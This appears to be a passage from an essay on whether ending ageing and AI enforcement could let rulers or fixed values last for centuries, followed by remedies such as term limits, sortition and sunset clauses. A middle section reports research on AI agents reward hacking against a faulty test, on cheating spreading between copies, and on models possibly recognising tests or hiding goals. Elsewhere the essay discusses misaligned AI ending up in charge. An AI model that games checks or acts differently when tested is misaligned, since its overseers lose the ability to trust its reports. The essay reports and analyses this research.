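Some of these examples support Hanson's argument more than others. His source on companies found that their yearly risk of dying doesn't seem to depend on their age, so slow growth doesn't necessarily lead to an early end. Replacing a program also doesn't necessarily change its purpose. A bank can rewrite its payment software from scratch and still be the same bank with the same owners. An AI-enforced regime could likewise rebuild its systems every few decades, using the stored original to check that each new version served the old goals.

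"Rot" also covers two different problems. A body wears out because it fails to stay as it was at 25, and copying and resetting would be very good at preventing that. An empire more often fails because it doesn't adapt when the world changes. Resets would make that worse, since they deliberately remove what the system has learned. A regime with no rivals might survive for a long time despite being badly adapted, but one with strong neighbours probably would not.

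This would not reassure Hanson, who worries that a world government would stagnate. A stagnant government that nobody can remove is close to what people fear from lock-in. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that weak government may have been useful in the past because it let cultures compete. More capable government could let a society with harmful goals get worse faster. He thinks competition would correct this in the long run, though the transition might be painful.

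### Groups that never change, and their rivals

Hanson also disputes that immortality would lead to fixed values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 reply to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he notes that cities, clubs and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. He can easily imagine many immortals competing with one another, in which case none could impose its values on the rest. He concludes that MacAskill's argument requires one power to take over the world, and he is sceptical of the usual story in which a single AI system suddenly outgrows everyone else.

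Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, raised a related objection in the discussion under Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He doubts that groups will be "immortal", keeping the same form and a consistent level of power over very long periods. He argues that civilisation has never had much central control over its culture, and that culture could keep changing values even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. He accepts that AGI makes some kinds of lock-in more likely but thinks the radical versions are unlikely.

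The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that groups in power can now become immortal and that digital minds will be possible. His reply weakens the argument from history, since no city or nation has ever been able to consult an unchanged copy of its founders. But it doesn't show that anyone would choose to obey the copy. For the founders' values to stay in force, a government that had come to disagree with them would have to be unable to switch the copy off. That is why the robots in MacAskill's scenario obey the constitution rather than any living person.

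Barnett also argues that the power needed to conquer the world grows with technology, so someone who invents a gun gains little if everyone else can have guns too. If several countries had AI of similar strength, each might be secure at home while losing influence abroad. Regimes whose goals made them grow faster would tend to gain influence, and evolution would continue among regimes instead of among people.

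How long competition could prevent a freeze depends on whether the rivals can make peace. Barnett and Wei Dai, another commenter, disagreed about whether people and AI systems could avoid conflict, but their reasoning also applies to rival states. Barnett said that war usually leaves both sides worse off than trade, so rational powers should bargain. Wei Dai answered that each bargain needs assurance that the stronger side won't break it later, and that such assurance may be unavailable. AI-enforced treaties are meant to provide it. Competition therefore seems a good safeguard against a freeze for as long as rivals can't inspect each other's machines. Once they can, they might jointly lock in a division of the world.

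In his book, MacAskill proposed limits on competition between nations to give humanity time to reflect on its values. Hanson replied that any body powerful enough to enforce those limits could cause the lock-in they were supposed to prevent.

### When learning changes the goal

People store their values as a jumble of habits, feelings and rules of thumb, which is one reason experience changes them. If AI systems store values the same way, learning about the world will sometimes change their values too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take this possibility seriously, and their main defence is a copy of the AI that is reset to its original state.

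The briefing is a weak point in the defence. Suppose the original AGI of 2040 has to decide in 2340 whether a new kind of mind has the right to vote. It would first have to learn a good deal about those minds and the society they live in, and whoever selects the facts can influence the answer. Giving different copies different summaries reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. There is also no neutral way to tell drift from learning. If a well-informed copy rejects one of the founders' rules, it may have been corrupted, or it may have noticed something that would have changed the founders' minds too.

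Finnveden and his co-authors suggest having a less informed copy of the AI examine a summary of a better-informed copy's reasoning. If the less informed copy is confident that the reasoning breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the institution treats the case as drift. This test is sensible if the institution cares more about staying consistent than about being right. An institution that also wanted to correct its mistakes would sometimes have to accept the better-informed copy's conclusion over the other's objection, and it would then no longer be fully locked in.

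They also mention that all institutions willing to think hard about ethics might end up with similar values, wherever they started. In that case, only institutions that refused to do so could keep an arbitrary creed.

### How faithful AI systems are in late 2026

These safeguards rely on copies that can check, correct and outvote one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents from six leading models to test how agents affect one another's honesty. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or dishonestly by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

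When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed later cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Catching cheats only partly prevented more cheating. In an experiment with an AI reviewer, the reviewer let through only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw a cheat then cheated themselves, even though the record nearly always marked it as rejected.

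Majority votes have a serious problem if AI copies imitate cheating that they have seen succeed. If each of eleven copies independently had a 7% chance of cheating, a dishonest majority would occur about once in 25,000 votes. If all eleven had seen the same successful cheat and each had a 94% chance of copying it, a dishonest majority would be almost certain. Voting removes only errors that the voters don't share, and copies of one model that read the same records will share many.

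The results give more support to resets. Agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, against 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the figure dropped to 39%. Resetting removed most of the bad influence, as Finnveden and his co-authors would expect. But about a third of the agents cheated even without that influence. Vaid traced much of this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. A reset wouldn't remove a loophole like this, because it restores the system's original rules.

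Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating when they came early. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut that to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so cheating does not inevitably spread among AI agents. But 84 cases without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.5%, and an earlier study that Vaid cites found that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival from OpenAI. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. An agent that cheats on a faulty software test might behave better or worse if asked to help overturn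 an election.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe hidden goals that affected their behaviour everywhere, but it listed several ways this could be wrong. The models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than the company believed, or they might misbehave only in particular situations that are hard to find.

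The evaluation group METR checked this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

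That reason for reassurance will not last if models keep improving, and an AI able to enforce a constitution would have to be highly capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk from the July models low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating research. So capable AI may arrive well before anyone can show that it is faithful.

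This evidence is a poor guide to what a patient and very rich institution could build in 2060. Finnveden and his co-authors have in mind systems that their makers designed for stability and tested at great expense, whereas today's companies are competing to sell useful products. Researchers may also learn to read an AI system's goals directly. But the current evidence does rule out any claim that a government could safely entrust its constitution to existing models.

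Proving faithfulness over centuries would be hard even with much better systems. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, an institution would need a risk of fatal failure of about 0.07% a year. Showing this with 95% confidence by trial alone would take about 4,300 years of operation without such a failure. Simulations could supply those years quickly, but they would count only if the AI could not tell it was being simulated. Anthropic already lists an AI's ability to recognize tests as a weakness of its own tests. Inspecting the AI's goals directly might be faster.

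If alignment fails, power may not keep passing from one human ruler to another. A ruler might install AI soldiers and judges long before anyone could prove they were loyal, because they were cheaper or a rival had already done so. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the most likely result of widespread, badly aligned AGI is that the AI systems end up in charge. The ruler would then lose power, but people would have no say in what replaced him.

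## Calculating the joint effect of long lives and AI enforcement

A ruler's chance of losing power in a given year is roughly the sum of the chances from each cause, so a simple model can show what happens when medicine removes one cause and AI enforcement reduces the others. The figures below are illustrative, not a forecast, because nobody knows how much AI would protect a ruler.

### From 12 years in power to 160

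Sandberg's estimate implies a hazard of 1/48 a year from ageing and 1/16 from everything else. Rulers then average 12 years in power, or 16 if ageing ends. Suppose that AI soldiers, police and officials removed 90% of the second hazard, cutting it to 1/160. If rulers still aged, their average time in power would be:

1 / (1/48 + 1/160) = 480/13 ≈ 37 years

Rulers who had AI enforcement and did not age would stay in power for 160 years on average. Ending ageing adds 4 years on its own and AI adds 25, but the two together add 148. At present, a ruler who did not age would usually still lose power to a rival before long. Once AI has removed most rivals, ageing causes about three-quarters of the remaining losses of power, so ending it extends rulers' time in power far more.

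Adding AI enforcement to the end of ageing would make very long reigns much more likely. If only ageing ended, 0.2% of rulers (e^(−100/16)) would stay in power for more than 100 years. With AI enforcement as well, about 54% (e^(−100/160)) would.

The figure of 37 years for AI alone is too high because it assumes a constant ageing hazard, under which a ruler of 120 is no more likely to die than one of 50. Someone who took power at 50 would then have a 7% chance of still ruling at 150. The mortality model used earlier, in which the risk of death doubles every eight years, is more realistic. Under that model, a ruler who took power at 50 would rule for an average of about 12 years today, which happens to match Sandberg's figure, and 25 years with AI alone, rather than 37. Even if AI removed every danger except ageing, the average could not exceed 27 years, the remaining life expectancy at 50.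 Ending ageing would therefore multiply a protected ruler's average term by more than six, compared with about four under the constant hazard.

### What the result depends on

The results depend mostly on the assumption that AI removes 90% of the other risks. The table shows average years in power under different assumptions, followed by an ageless ruler's chance of staying in power for a century.

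| Effect of AI on the other risks | Constant ageing hazard | Ageing hazard that rises with age | No ageing | Chance of passing 100 years without ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 16 | 0.2% |
| Removes half | 19 | 17 | 32 | 4% |
| Removes 90% | 37 | 25 | 160 | 54% |
| Doubles them | 7 | 7 | 8 | under 0.001% |

If AI removed only half the other risks, an ageless ruler would stay in power for an average of 32 years, less than Franco did while ageing normally. AI might also help a ruler's opponents. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that new technology could help people share information and support a resistance movement, and plotters inside the government could use AI too. If this doubled the risk of overthrow, ageless rulers would leave office sooner than ordinary ones do now.

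AI could also speed up events. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in their paper for Forethought, expect wars and shifts of power to come more often if AI speeds up the thinking and invention behind them. If each year brought ten years' worth of upheaval, the hazard of 1/16 would rise to 10/16, and removing 90% of that would only bring it back to 1/16.

The model also assumes that AI never betrays its owner. Adding a 1% yearly chance of betrayal would cut an ageless ruler's average reign from 160 years to 62, and his chance of ruling for more than a century from 54% to 20%.

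All these figures assume that someone has already taken power and has AI that can protect him. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism, a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia, at below 1%, though it calls its calculation highly simplified. Such a regime would have to arise, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will shape the very long run, but he is counting many outcomes besides totalitarianism, including good ones.

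### Why an ageless ruler would keep seeking more safety

The model assumes that rulers behave the same regardless of how long they expect to live. MacAskill expects them to behave differently, because someone who will live for centuries gains more by keeping power.

By the same numbers, this incentive could be strong. Suppose a ruler's AI has already removed 90% of the threats to him, and he could halve the rest. If he took power at 50 and aged normally, doing so would raise his expected term from about 25 years to 26. If he were ageless, it would rise from 160 years to 320. An ageing ruler therefore soon gains almost nothing from more surveillance or another purge, but an ageless one may keep gaining from them.

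This depends on how much he cares about the distant future. If he valued each year of power 3% less than the year before, the extra 160 years would be worth less than three years of power now. Nobody knows whether a ruler who lived for centuries would become more patient.

Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for treatments against ageing, has argued that people could still assassinate an immortal tyrant. Charles Rubin replied in The New Atlantis that a tyrant with centuries to lose would take extreme care over his security. Potential assassins would also have centuries to lose, so fewer would try.

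Rulers with ordinary lifespans would also have reasons to seek unusual security. Finnveden and his co-authors note that if AI made politics much faster, leaders might need far more stable institutions just to live out their natural lives. Much of the work, such as setting up a system to vet every important AI, would come at the start. Extending the protection from decades to centuries might then take little more effort.

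### When short entrenchment grows into lock-in

A ruler might use that protection to reach MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", where each stage of secure rule lets him secure another twice as long. If the first stage lasts ten years, the second lasts twenty and the third forty. How long his government lasts depends on whether its chance of failing also falls from one stage to the next.

| Chance of failure | Survives 7 stages (1,270 years) | Survives 17 stages (1.3 million years) |
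|---|---|---|
| 10% in every stage | 48% | 17% |
| 10% in the first stage, then half as much each time | 81% | 81% |
| Constant 1/160 a year, for comparison | 0.04% | practically none |

The government in the first row becomes steadily safer but will still fall eventually. It has a good chance of lasting indefinitely only in the second row.

Past autocrats have entrenched themselves more slowly than either of the first two rows requires. In the most autocratic systems that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied, a ruler's yearly risk of losing power roughly halved each time his years in power quadrupled, whereas in the first row it halves each time they double. AI might speed up entrenchment, but there is no historical example of a government reaching escape velocity.

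Ageing interrupts the process early. A ruler who took power at 50 would be 60 at the end of the first stage, 80 at the end of the second and 120 at the end of the third. He would have slightly less than an even chance of living to the end of the second stage, and if he died, a successor with other priorities might stop the process. An ageless ruler could complete every stage himself.

Lock-in is easier to start because nobody has to plan for a million years at the outset. Finnveden and his co-authors observe that a government could spread the cost over centuries, improve its technology along the way and decide later which values to fix. MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (Forethought, 2025) adds that entrenchment can also deepen over time, as a group might at first secure only its own position and later fix particular laws.

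He also describes a benign version, in which the country leading in AI might pause development for one month, find that it needed longer to think, and extend the pause again and again. A global convention might likewise adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it. Repeated short extensions could give people more time to make decisions than anyone would grant them all at once. Temporary emergency powers also become permanent this way, so much would depend on who decided each extension.

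### Fixing values without long lives

A ruler might not need to live long if his values could outlive him. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AGI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo (the party's ruling committee), the police and the army. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely if no outsider interfered.

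Stalin is an imperfect example because he killed many of his closest colleagues, and a copy that shared his suspicion and his wish to rule in person might see the other copies as rivals. Copying works better for someone who cares more about a cause than about being in charge.

AI systems trained to be loyal would avoid this problem. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime could secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters much more easily than from people. According to 80,000 Hours, a dictator could leave such a system in control of the army and the surveillance network, with orders to pursue his goals after he died. That may appeal to rulers who have been disappointed by efforts to extend life. Nazarbayev spent millions of dollars of state money on such efforts, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

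Rulers could also design the people who come after them, and MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems designed this way. A dictator would not need to spy on subjects who all wanted him in power.

The difficulty is keeping a value intact through many generations of AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses this using the example of a promise the United States might make to other countries that its AI will never help it trample on them. Each system would have to refuse to help build a successor without the same guarantee, which is presumably much harder than controlling one system. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing the guarantee on, the guarantee would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations. An institution that kept using its original AI would avoid this problem, but its technology would fall behind.

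People might also fix their own values. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who alters his brain so that no evidence can shake his faith, or a party member who makes his loyalty irreversible to prove it. Social pressure might lead ordinary people to do the same with views their community considers essential. This would make long lives more dangerous by preventing the slow changes of mind that ageless people would otherwise go through.

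### A living ruler compared with stored values

A living ruler can change his mind. Jerry Rawlings, for example, seized power in Ghana in 1981 as a left-wing radical, turned to free-market policies within two years and stepped down in 2001 after two elected terms. An AI regularly reset to its founder's original wishes could not adjust to changes like these. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that people usually see the ability to modify an AI's goals as a protection against accidents, and that permanent guarantees would deliberately suppress that ability.

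But Rawlings was unusual. Treisman found that autocrats become less likely to move towards democracy the longer they stay in office. MacAskill also doubts that a world dictator would reflect much, since a dictator could avoid ever hearing an opposing view. People ruthless enough to win that position are also more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. De Grey suggests that one lasting tyrant may still be better than a series in which each is worse than the last, citing Lenin and Stalin. Rubin answers that the lasting tyrant's character would probably get worse.

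#### Living with the consequences

Longer lives might make rulers more careful about the future because they would still be there when it came. If a policy causes harm 50 years later, a ruler facing today's risks of death and overthrow has less than a 2% chance of still being in power. A ruler with both AI protection and an ageless body would have a 73% chance.

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explained why this might matter by comparing rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, but one who taxes the same people every year has a reason to protect them and leave them enough to make work worthwhile. If he expects to lose power soon, he gains more by robbing them. Suppose a farm is worth $100,000 and brings in $5,000 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last 12 years would collect $60,000, so he gains more by seizing the farm. Taxing it becomes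 more profitable only if he expects to last more than 20 years.

Olson's secure ruler is self-interested. He still sets taxes at whatever level brings in the most money, and spends much of it on armies and palaces. *No Country for Old Men* found a link between a dictator's time horizon and growth, which supports that part of Olson's argument.

Park (2024), in *A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship*, uses a mathematical model to reach the opposite conclusion. In the model, growth produces an educated middle class that wants democracy, so a dictator who looks further ahead invests less and keeps his country poorer. But the economy keeps growing if the middle class poses no threat and investment is profitable enough. AI enforcement could remove that threat, so an ageless ruler might let his country grow rich without ever allowing democracy.

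Growth is also a poor sign that a ruler cares about his people. In *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025) combined measures of health, education, other public goods and the quality of government decisions for more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. Democracies scored higher on average in every decade. Some autocracies grew extremely fast, but the researchers found no similar group of autocracies that did unusually well on these wider measures. They conclude that fast growth under autocracy probably came from the regime's self-interest.

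Time in power may also make rulers worse at judging their own interests. Papaioannou and van Zanden, in *The dictator effect*, blame the harm from long rule partly on poor information and partly on changes in the ruler's personality. Honest AI advisers might fix the poor information if the ruler listened to them, but a treatment for ageing would not obviously fix the changes in personality.

#### Whether long-lived people would check one another

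In the comments on Cotton-Barratt's post, Heye Groß argued that very long lives would encourage cooperation. People may gain by cheating someone they will deal with only once, but if they expect to keep meeting indefinitely, the other person can punish them later, so honesty is the better choice. This argument assumes that neither person can get rid of the other, so it doesn't apply to a ruler who can permanently eliminate a rival.

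Matt Brooks thought that decent people would increasingly outnumber tyrants, because people who seize power put their own lives at risk. Lukas Gloor replied that destroying is often easier than building, and that people without scruples have more ways to win. Cotton-Barratt feared that a dictator would attack the people most able to resist him. Brooks's argument is more convincing for a world with many centres of power than for one under an established dictator.

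Suppose ten countries each had an ageless, AI-protected ruler with a 54% chance of lasting a century. If their fates were independent, the chance that all ten lasted would be 0.2%, and on average between four and five would fall. The fallen rulers' countries might then open up, or the surviving rulers might take them over, which would leave power in fewer hands.

### Separate results for persons, regimes and values

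For individual rulers, the combination has a far larger effect than either part. With the more realistic ageing hazard, ending ageing alone adds 4 years to the average term and AI alone adds about 13. The other 131 years of the increase require both, so life extension is important for anyone worried about one person ruling for centuries.

A mild version of this combination already exists if Nyrup is right that medicine and firmer control have together made dictators older. He links the trend to slower growth, more repression and more international conflict. But those dictators still aged, so some of the harm may come from old age itself.

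Longer lives matter much less for regimes. The earlier estimate put their risk of collapse at about 3.3% a year, plus another 0.6 points from rulers' deaths. If AI removed 90% of both, a regime would last about 260 years on average. Ending ageing as well would raise that to about 300. But if AI prevented revolts without settling who took over when a ruler died, the average would be only about 110 years, and ending ageing would nearly triple it. To last, a regime therefore needs either a ruler who doesn't die or a reliable way to replace him, and AI might provide a way to replace him before ageing can be ended.

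Values could stay fixed without long-lived people, through stored minds, loyal AI or designed successors. But long lives could also help fix values without anyone planning it. Finnveden and his co-authors think the world's values might settle by default if major inventions had ended, people no longer died of old age, and anyone could cheaply build AI that served any goal equally well. New generations and competition would then do much less to change which values prevailed.

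In one respect, longer lives could keep values more open. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they could not later change. A founder might therefore keep for himself the right to amend its rules. While he lived, others could still persuade him to change them. If he died without passing that right on, the AI would keep enforcing his last instructions, and nobody would have the authority to change them.

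## Choosing rules that force turnover

A society that could stop ageing would have to either withhold the treatment, so that death kept removing people from power, or find other ways to remove them.

### Whether to delay life extension

Cotton-Barratt and Matt Brooks argued about delaying immortality in the comments on the post against it. Cotton-Barratt agreed that starting now would be much safer than starting a thousand years ago, but wondered whether waiting another 200 years would be safer still. Brooks replied that waiting would condemn billions of people to die at about 80. Using numbers he admitted making up, he supposed that the delay would cut the risk of permanent totalitarian rule from 0.4% to 0.39%, which he thought was far too little to justify the deaths.

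Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris that about 100,000 people die of age-related conditions every day. Over 200 years, that comes to 7.3 billion deaths. Brooks's reduction in risk is one chance in 10,000, so the delay would save more lives than it cost only if permanent tyranny would cost more than:

7.3 billion × 10,000 = 73 trillion lives

That is about 9,000 times the number of people alive today. If waiting cut the risk by a full percentage point, the figure would fall to 730 billion. Another commenter, Ben Millwood, pointed out that a permanent tyranny could also cause billions of premature deaths. Cotton-Barratt added that people who care deeply about future generations might not want to risk the entire future to save billions now. Some of them expect far more than 73 trillion people to live eventually, so they might choose to wait even for Brooks's tiny reduction. Nobody has a serious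 estimate of how much a delay would reduce the risk, so the calculation can't settle the argument.

There is also the practical objection that a delay would have to bind the rulers it was meant to stop, and Russia's government is already paying for its own research. If democracies went without the treatment and one autocrat got it anyway, he would be the only ruler who did not age.

*Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators*, an article on the website Lifespan.io, compares delaying life extension to leaving everyone with a curable disease so that a tyrant will eventually die of it. It adds that the tyrant would have decades to choose an heir. Most regimes do survive a ruler's natural death, which supports this point. The article's claim that people usually overthrow tyrants is less convincing, because its list of fallen tyrants leaves out most of those who died in office.

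The commenter AllAmericanBreakfast thought that research would probably add about one year of life at a time. Society could then watch the effects of each advance and adjust before the next. That seems better than a 200-year ban, provided the adjustments include new rules on tenure. Such rules would be easier to pass while most people in office still expected to retire.

Sandberg thought the solution was "rather simple, term limits", and he would extend them to ordinary jobs, perhaps with a limit of a century in the same job. Cotton-Barratt liked the idea but doubted anyone would adopt it. A century looks too long for a university, where a department with 30 posts would hire only three people a decade.

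### Limits on years served

A term limit matters much more for a ruler who doesn't age. Under the earlier assumptions, rulers average 12 years in power today and would average 160 with AI protection and no ageing. If all of them obeyed a ten-year limit, the averages would be:

12 × (1 − e^(−10/12)) ≈ 6.8 years

160 × (1 − e^(−10/160)) ≈ 9.7 years

Under rules that force turnover, long life and AI enforcement together would add about three years to the average reign instead of 148. This estimate depends on whether rulers obey those rules, which is a separate problem.

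Even when leaders obey term limits, the change may be shallow, as it was in Mexico. In 2002 the political scientist John Carey and his colleagues surveyed legislators in all fifty US states, some of which had recently limited legislators' terms. The limits had barely changed the kinds of people who won seats, but they had weakened committee chairs and party leaders and given governors and permanent officials more influence. Limiting one group's terms can therefore move power to people whose terms have no limit, and if AI systems held those positions, they might never leave.

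Term limits also stop voters from keeping a leader they like, and they remove the reward for governing well in the last term. The economists Timothy Besley and Anne Case studied US governors between 1950 and 1986. When a Democratic governor could not run again, state taxes and spending rose and incomes in the state were lower.

Forcing leaders out of office would have a further drawback if people did not age. A president who leaves office at 60 today has perhaps 20 years left, but an ageless one might have centuries. He could use his last term to do favours for future employers, or spend the next hundred years running the party from outside. A lifetime ban on returning to the post would not prevent either.

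### Maximum ages

Many countries make judges retire at about 70 or 75. Mandatory retirement brings new people into a post, and US universities hired fewer new professors after they lost the power to impose it. But it also removes people who are still excellent at their jobs.

The usual reason for accepting age limits is that a birth date is an easy-to-check guide to failing health and is less humiliating than a medical test. If nobody aged, a judge of 300 could be as fit as one of 30, so this reason would no longer apply. A test of mental ability would still identify someone with a brain injury, but healthy people could pass it for centuries, so it would not produce turnover.

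Keeping the old age limits would have a strange result. In an ageless population with a 0.1% yearly death rate, and just enough births to replace the dead, the share of adults between 18 and 75 would eventually be:

1 − e^(−0.001 × 57) ≈ 6%

A retirement age of 75 would then bar about 94% of adults from serving as judges, compared with roughly 10% in the United States today.

The case for limiting years served doesn't depend on health. Treisman found that autocrats made fewer moves towards democracy the longer they had been in office, whatever their age, and scientists start citing older work long before their minds decline. People who have finished a term can also move to a different post, whereas those who pass a maximum age can never become eligible again.

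Age limits would still be useful for a while if the first treatments added only ten or twenty years of life. Germany already combines an age limit with a term limit for its constitutional judges, who leave after 12 years or at 68, whichever comes first. If ageing ended, Germany could drop the age limit and keep the term limit.

### Fixed terms for judges and founders

The best-known proposal for the US Supreme Court is a single 18-year term for each of the nine justices. With staggered terms, a seat would fall vacant every two years, or 50 times a century. If ageless justices had life tenure, there might be only about five vacancies a century. Every president would make two appointments per four-year term, and justices could no longer delay retirement until a president they liked took office.

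The drawback is that the court's makeup would follow election results more closely. A party that won three presidential elections in a row would appoint six of the nine justices. Some people would welcome that, but a court whose majority changes every decade or so may offer minorities less protection.

The proposal would work just as well without ageing, except that former justices would accumulate. With one leaving every two years and living another 1,000 years on average, there would eventually be about 500 former justices and nine on the bench. A single term prevents justices from courting whoever could reappoint them, but they could still court law firms that might employ them for the next two centuries, so the rule would probably need restrictions on later jobs.

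Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that founders' control expire after ten or fifteen years, a rule that would also work if founders did not age. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared 157 companies with special shares. Seven or more years after going public, companies whose founders had permanent control traded at a marked discount to those whose founders' control would expire. Companies that accept an expiry date may be better run in other ways, so the date may not explain the whole gap.

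An expiry date on a founder's special shares leaves the founder's long-term plans vulnerable to impatient investors. But what follows is simple, because the shares become ordinary ones and the company continues under rules that thousands of other companies already use. A condition tied to the founders' deaths, like the one on Anthropic's founder share, would give far less certainty if the founders stopped ageing.

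### Choosing people by lot

Howard worried that term limits alone would be too fragile a check on "forever leaders" and asked what else might help. One reader suggested sortition (choosing officials by lot) with frequent replacement, as in ancient Athens. The Athenians drew the 500 members of their council by lot each year, and a man could serve only twice in his life.

Sortition, or choosing officeholders by lot, replaces a whole body of people at once, and incumbents can't stay by winning an election or choose their successors. Modern evidence comes mostly from assemblies that only advise. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens spent months considering the country's near-total ban on abortion, which politicians had long avoided, and recommended ending it. About 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. That is a good sign that ordinary people can reopen a settled question, but an advisory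 assembly offers little evidence of how they would handle an army or a budget.

The obvious drawback is that members who serve for a year are inexperienced and depend on permanent staff to explain the issues. In future, a single AI system might do this job for every member. A body chosen by lot also reflects the population it comes from, so if most people had held the same views for two centuries, most members would hold them too.

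The Athenian limit of two terms in a lifetime would need changing too. Suppose 20,000 men were eligible and nobody was born or died. They could fill 500 seats a year for:

20,000 × 2 / 500 = 80 years

In an ageless society, a lifetime limit on terms would eventually leave nobody eligible to serve. The society would have to replace the limit with a rest period, such as fifty years between terms.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

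Laws can remain in force after the people who made them are replaced. Sunset clauses address this by giving a law an expiry date. The most ambitious version would apply to every law, and its inventor chose the interval by calculating how fast people die.

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation has the right to bind the next. He concluded that a law keeps its authority only until most of the adults who were alive when it passed have died. He estimated this period using a table by the French naturalist Buffon that gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died. He imagined a society in which that many people were born every year and died at the ages in the table. Half of the people over 21 alive on any given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

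In such a society, the number of adults who die each year must equal the number of people who come of age, so the adult death rate is 10,675 / 348,417, or 3.1% a year. If that rate were the same at every age, half the adults would be dead after about 23 years. The actual time is shorter because older adults die at a higher rate.

Jefferson's reasoning lets a generation bind everyone for longer when people live longer. The simple mortality model used earlier gives about 28 years for a rich country today. With no ageing and a death rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, the limit would be the 693 years calculated earlier, so a rule intended to protect newcomers would do almost nothing for them.

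Suppose instead that a law lapsed once people who had come of age since it passed outnumbered those who were already adults. If new adults arrived each year at 1.7% of the original number and nobody died, that would take 1 / 0.017, or about 59 years. But if people stopped having children, the law would never lapse. The interval therefore has to be a fixed number of years, which doesn't depend on births or deaths.

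Jefferson also answered the objection that people can always repeal a law they dislike. He argued that factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal in practice, so a law with a time limit is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". This argument doesn't depend on people dying, and it would be stronger in an ageless society, where the factions might never go away.

### Madison's objections

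In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that Jefferson's idea was a great one but would cause serious trouble in practice. A constitution revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age. Each revision would create new factions, and if nobody agreed on a replacement in time, there might be no government at all.

He also thought the principle itself needed exceptions. The dead leave improvements as well as debts, and those who enjoy the improvements owe something for them. A country might borrow to fight off a conquest that would harm its people for generations, and it might need more than 19 years to repay the money.

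Madison also worried about letting ordinary laws expire, because most property rights depend on them. If those laws lapsed together, people who wanted the old rules back would fight people who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would have less reason to work hard on long projects. He preferred to assume that people consent to the laws they live under unless they say otherwise.

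His most useful point is that the factions and vetoes that make it hard to repeal a bad law would also make it hard to renew a good one if every law expired. Anyone who could block a vote would then have the power to end existing laws.

The danger of a sunset clause depends on what happens if nobody renews the rule. When a founder's special shares expire, ordinary shares replace them. When the US ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, ten years after it passed, the earlier law applied again. If a whole constitution expired, there might be no earlier law to return to. Sunset clauses therefore suit new powers and new institutions much better than they suit the basic rules of a state.

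Sunset clauses also don't guarantee that anyone will reconsider a law. Suppose a law comes up for renewal every 20 years. If each renewal has a 90% chance of success, the law will last 200 years on average, and if the chance is 99%, it will last 2,000.

### Asking voters on a schedule

Fourteen US states take a position between Jefferson's and Madison's. Their constitutions don't expire, but every 10, 16 or 20 years the state must ask voters whether to call a convention to rewrite them. According to *The Development of the Periodic State Constitutional Convention Referendum Since America’s Founding*, the question lets voters bypass legislatures that don't want to be reformed.

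Voters have lately been unwilling to call constitutional conventions. They approved at least seven between 1965 and 1984, when Rhode Island became the last state to say yes, as concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* shows. The next 36 votes, up to 2022, produced no convention. Rhode Island's voters refused another by 62.4% to 37.6% in 2024, according to the Rhode Island State Constitutional Convention Clearinghouse. Michigan Public's *Proposal 1 for constitutional convention fails in Michigan* (2026) reports that Michigan's voters refused one in November 2026, the 38th vote in a row without a convention.

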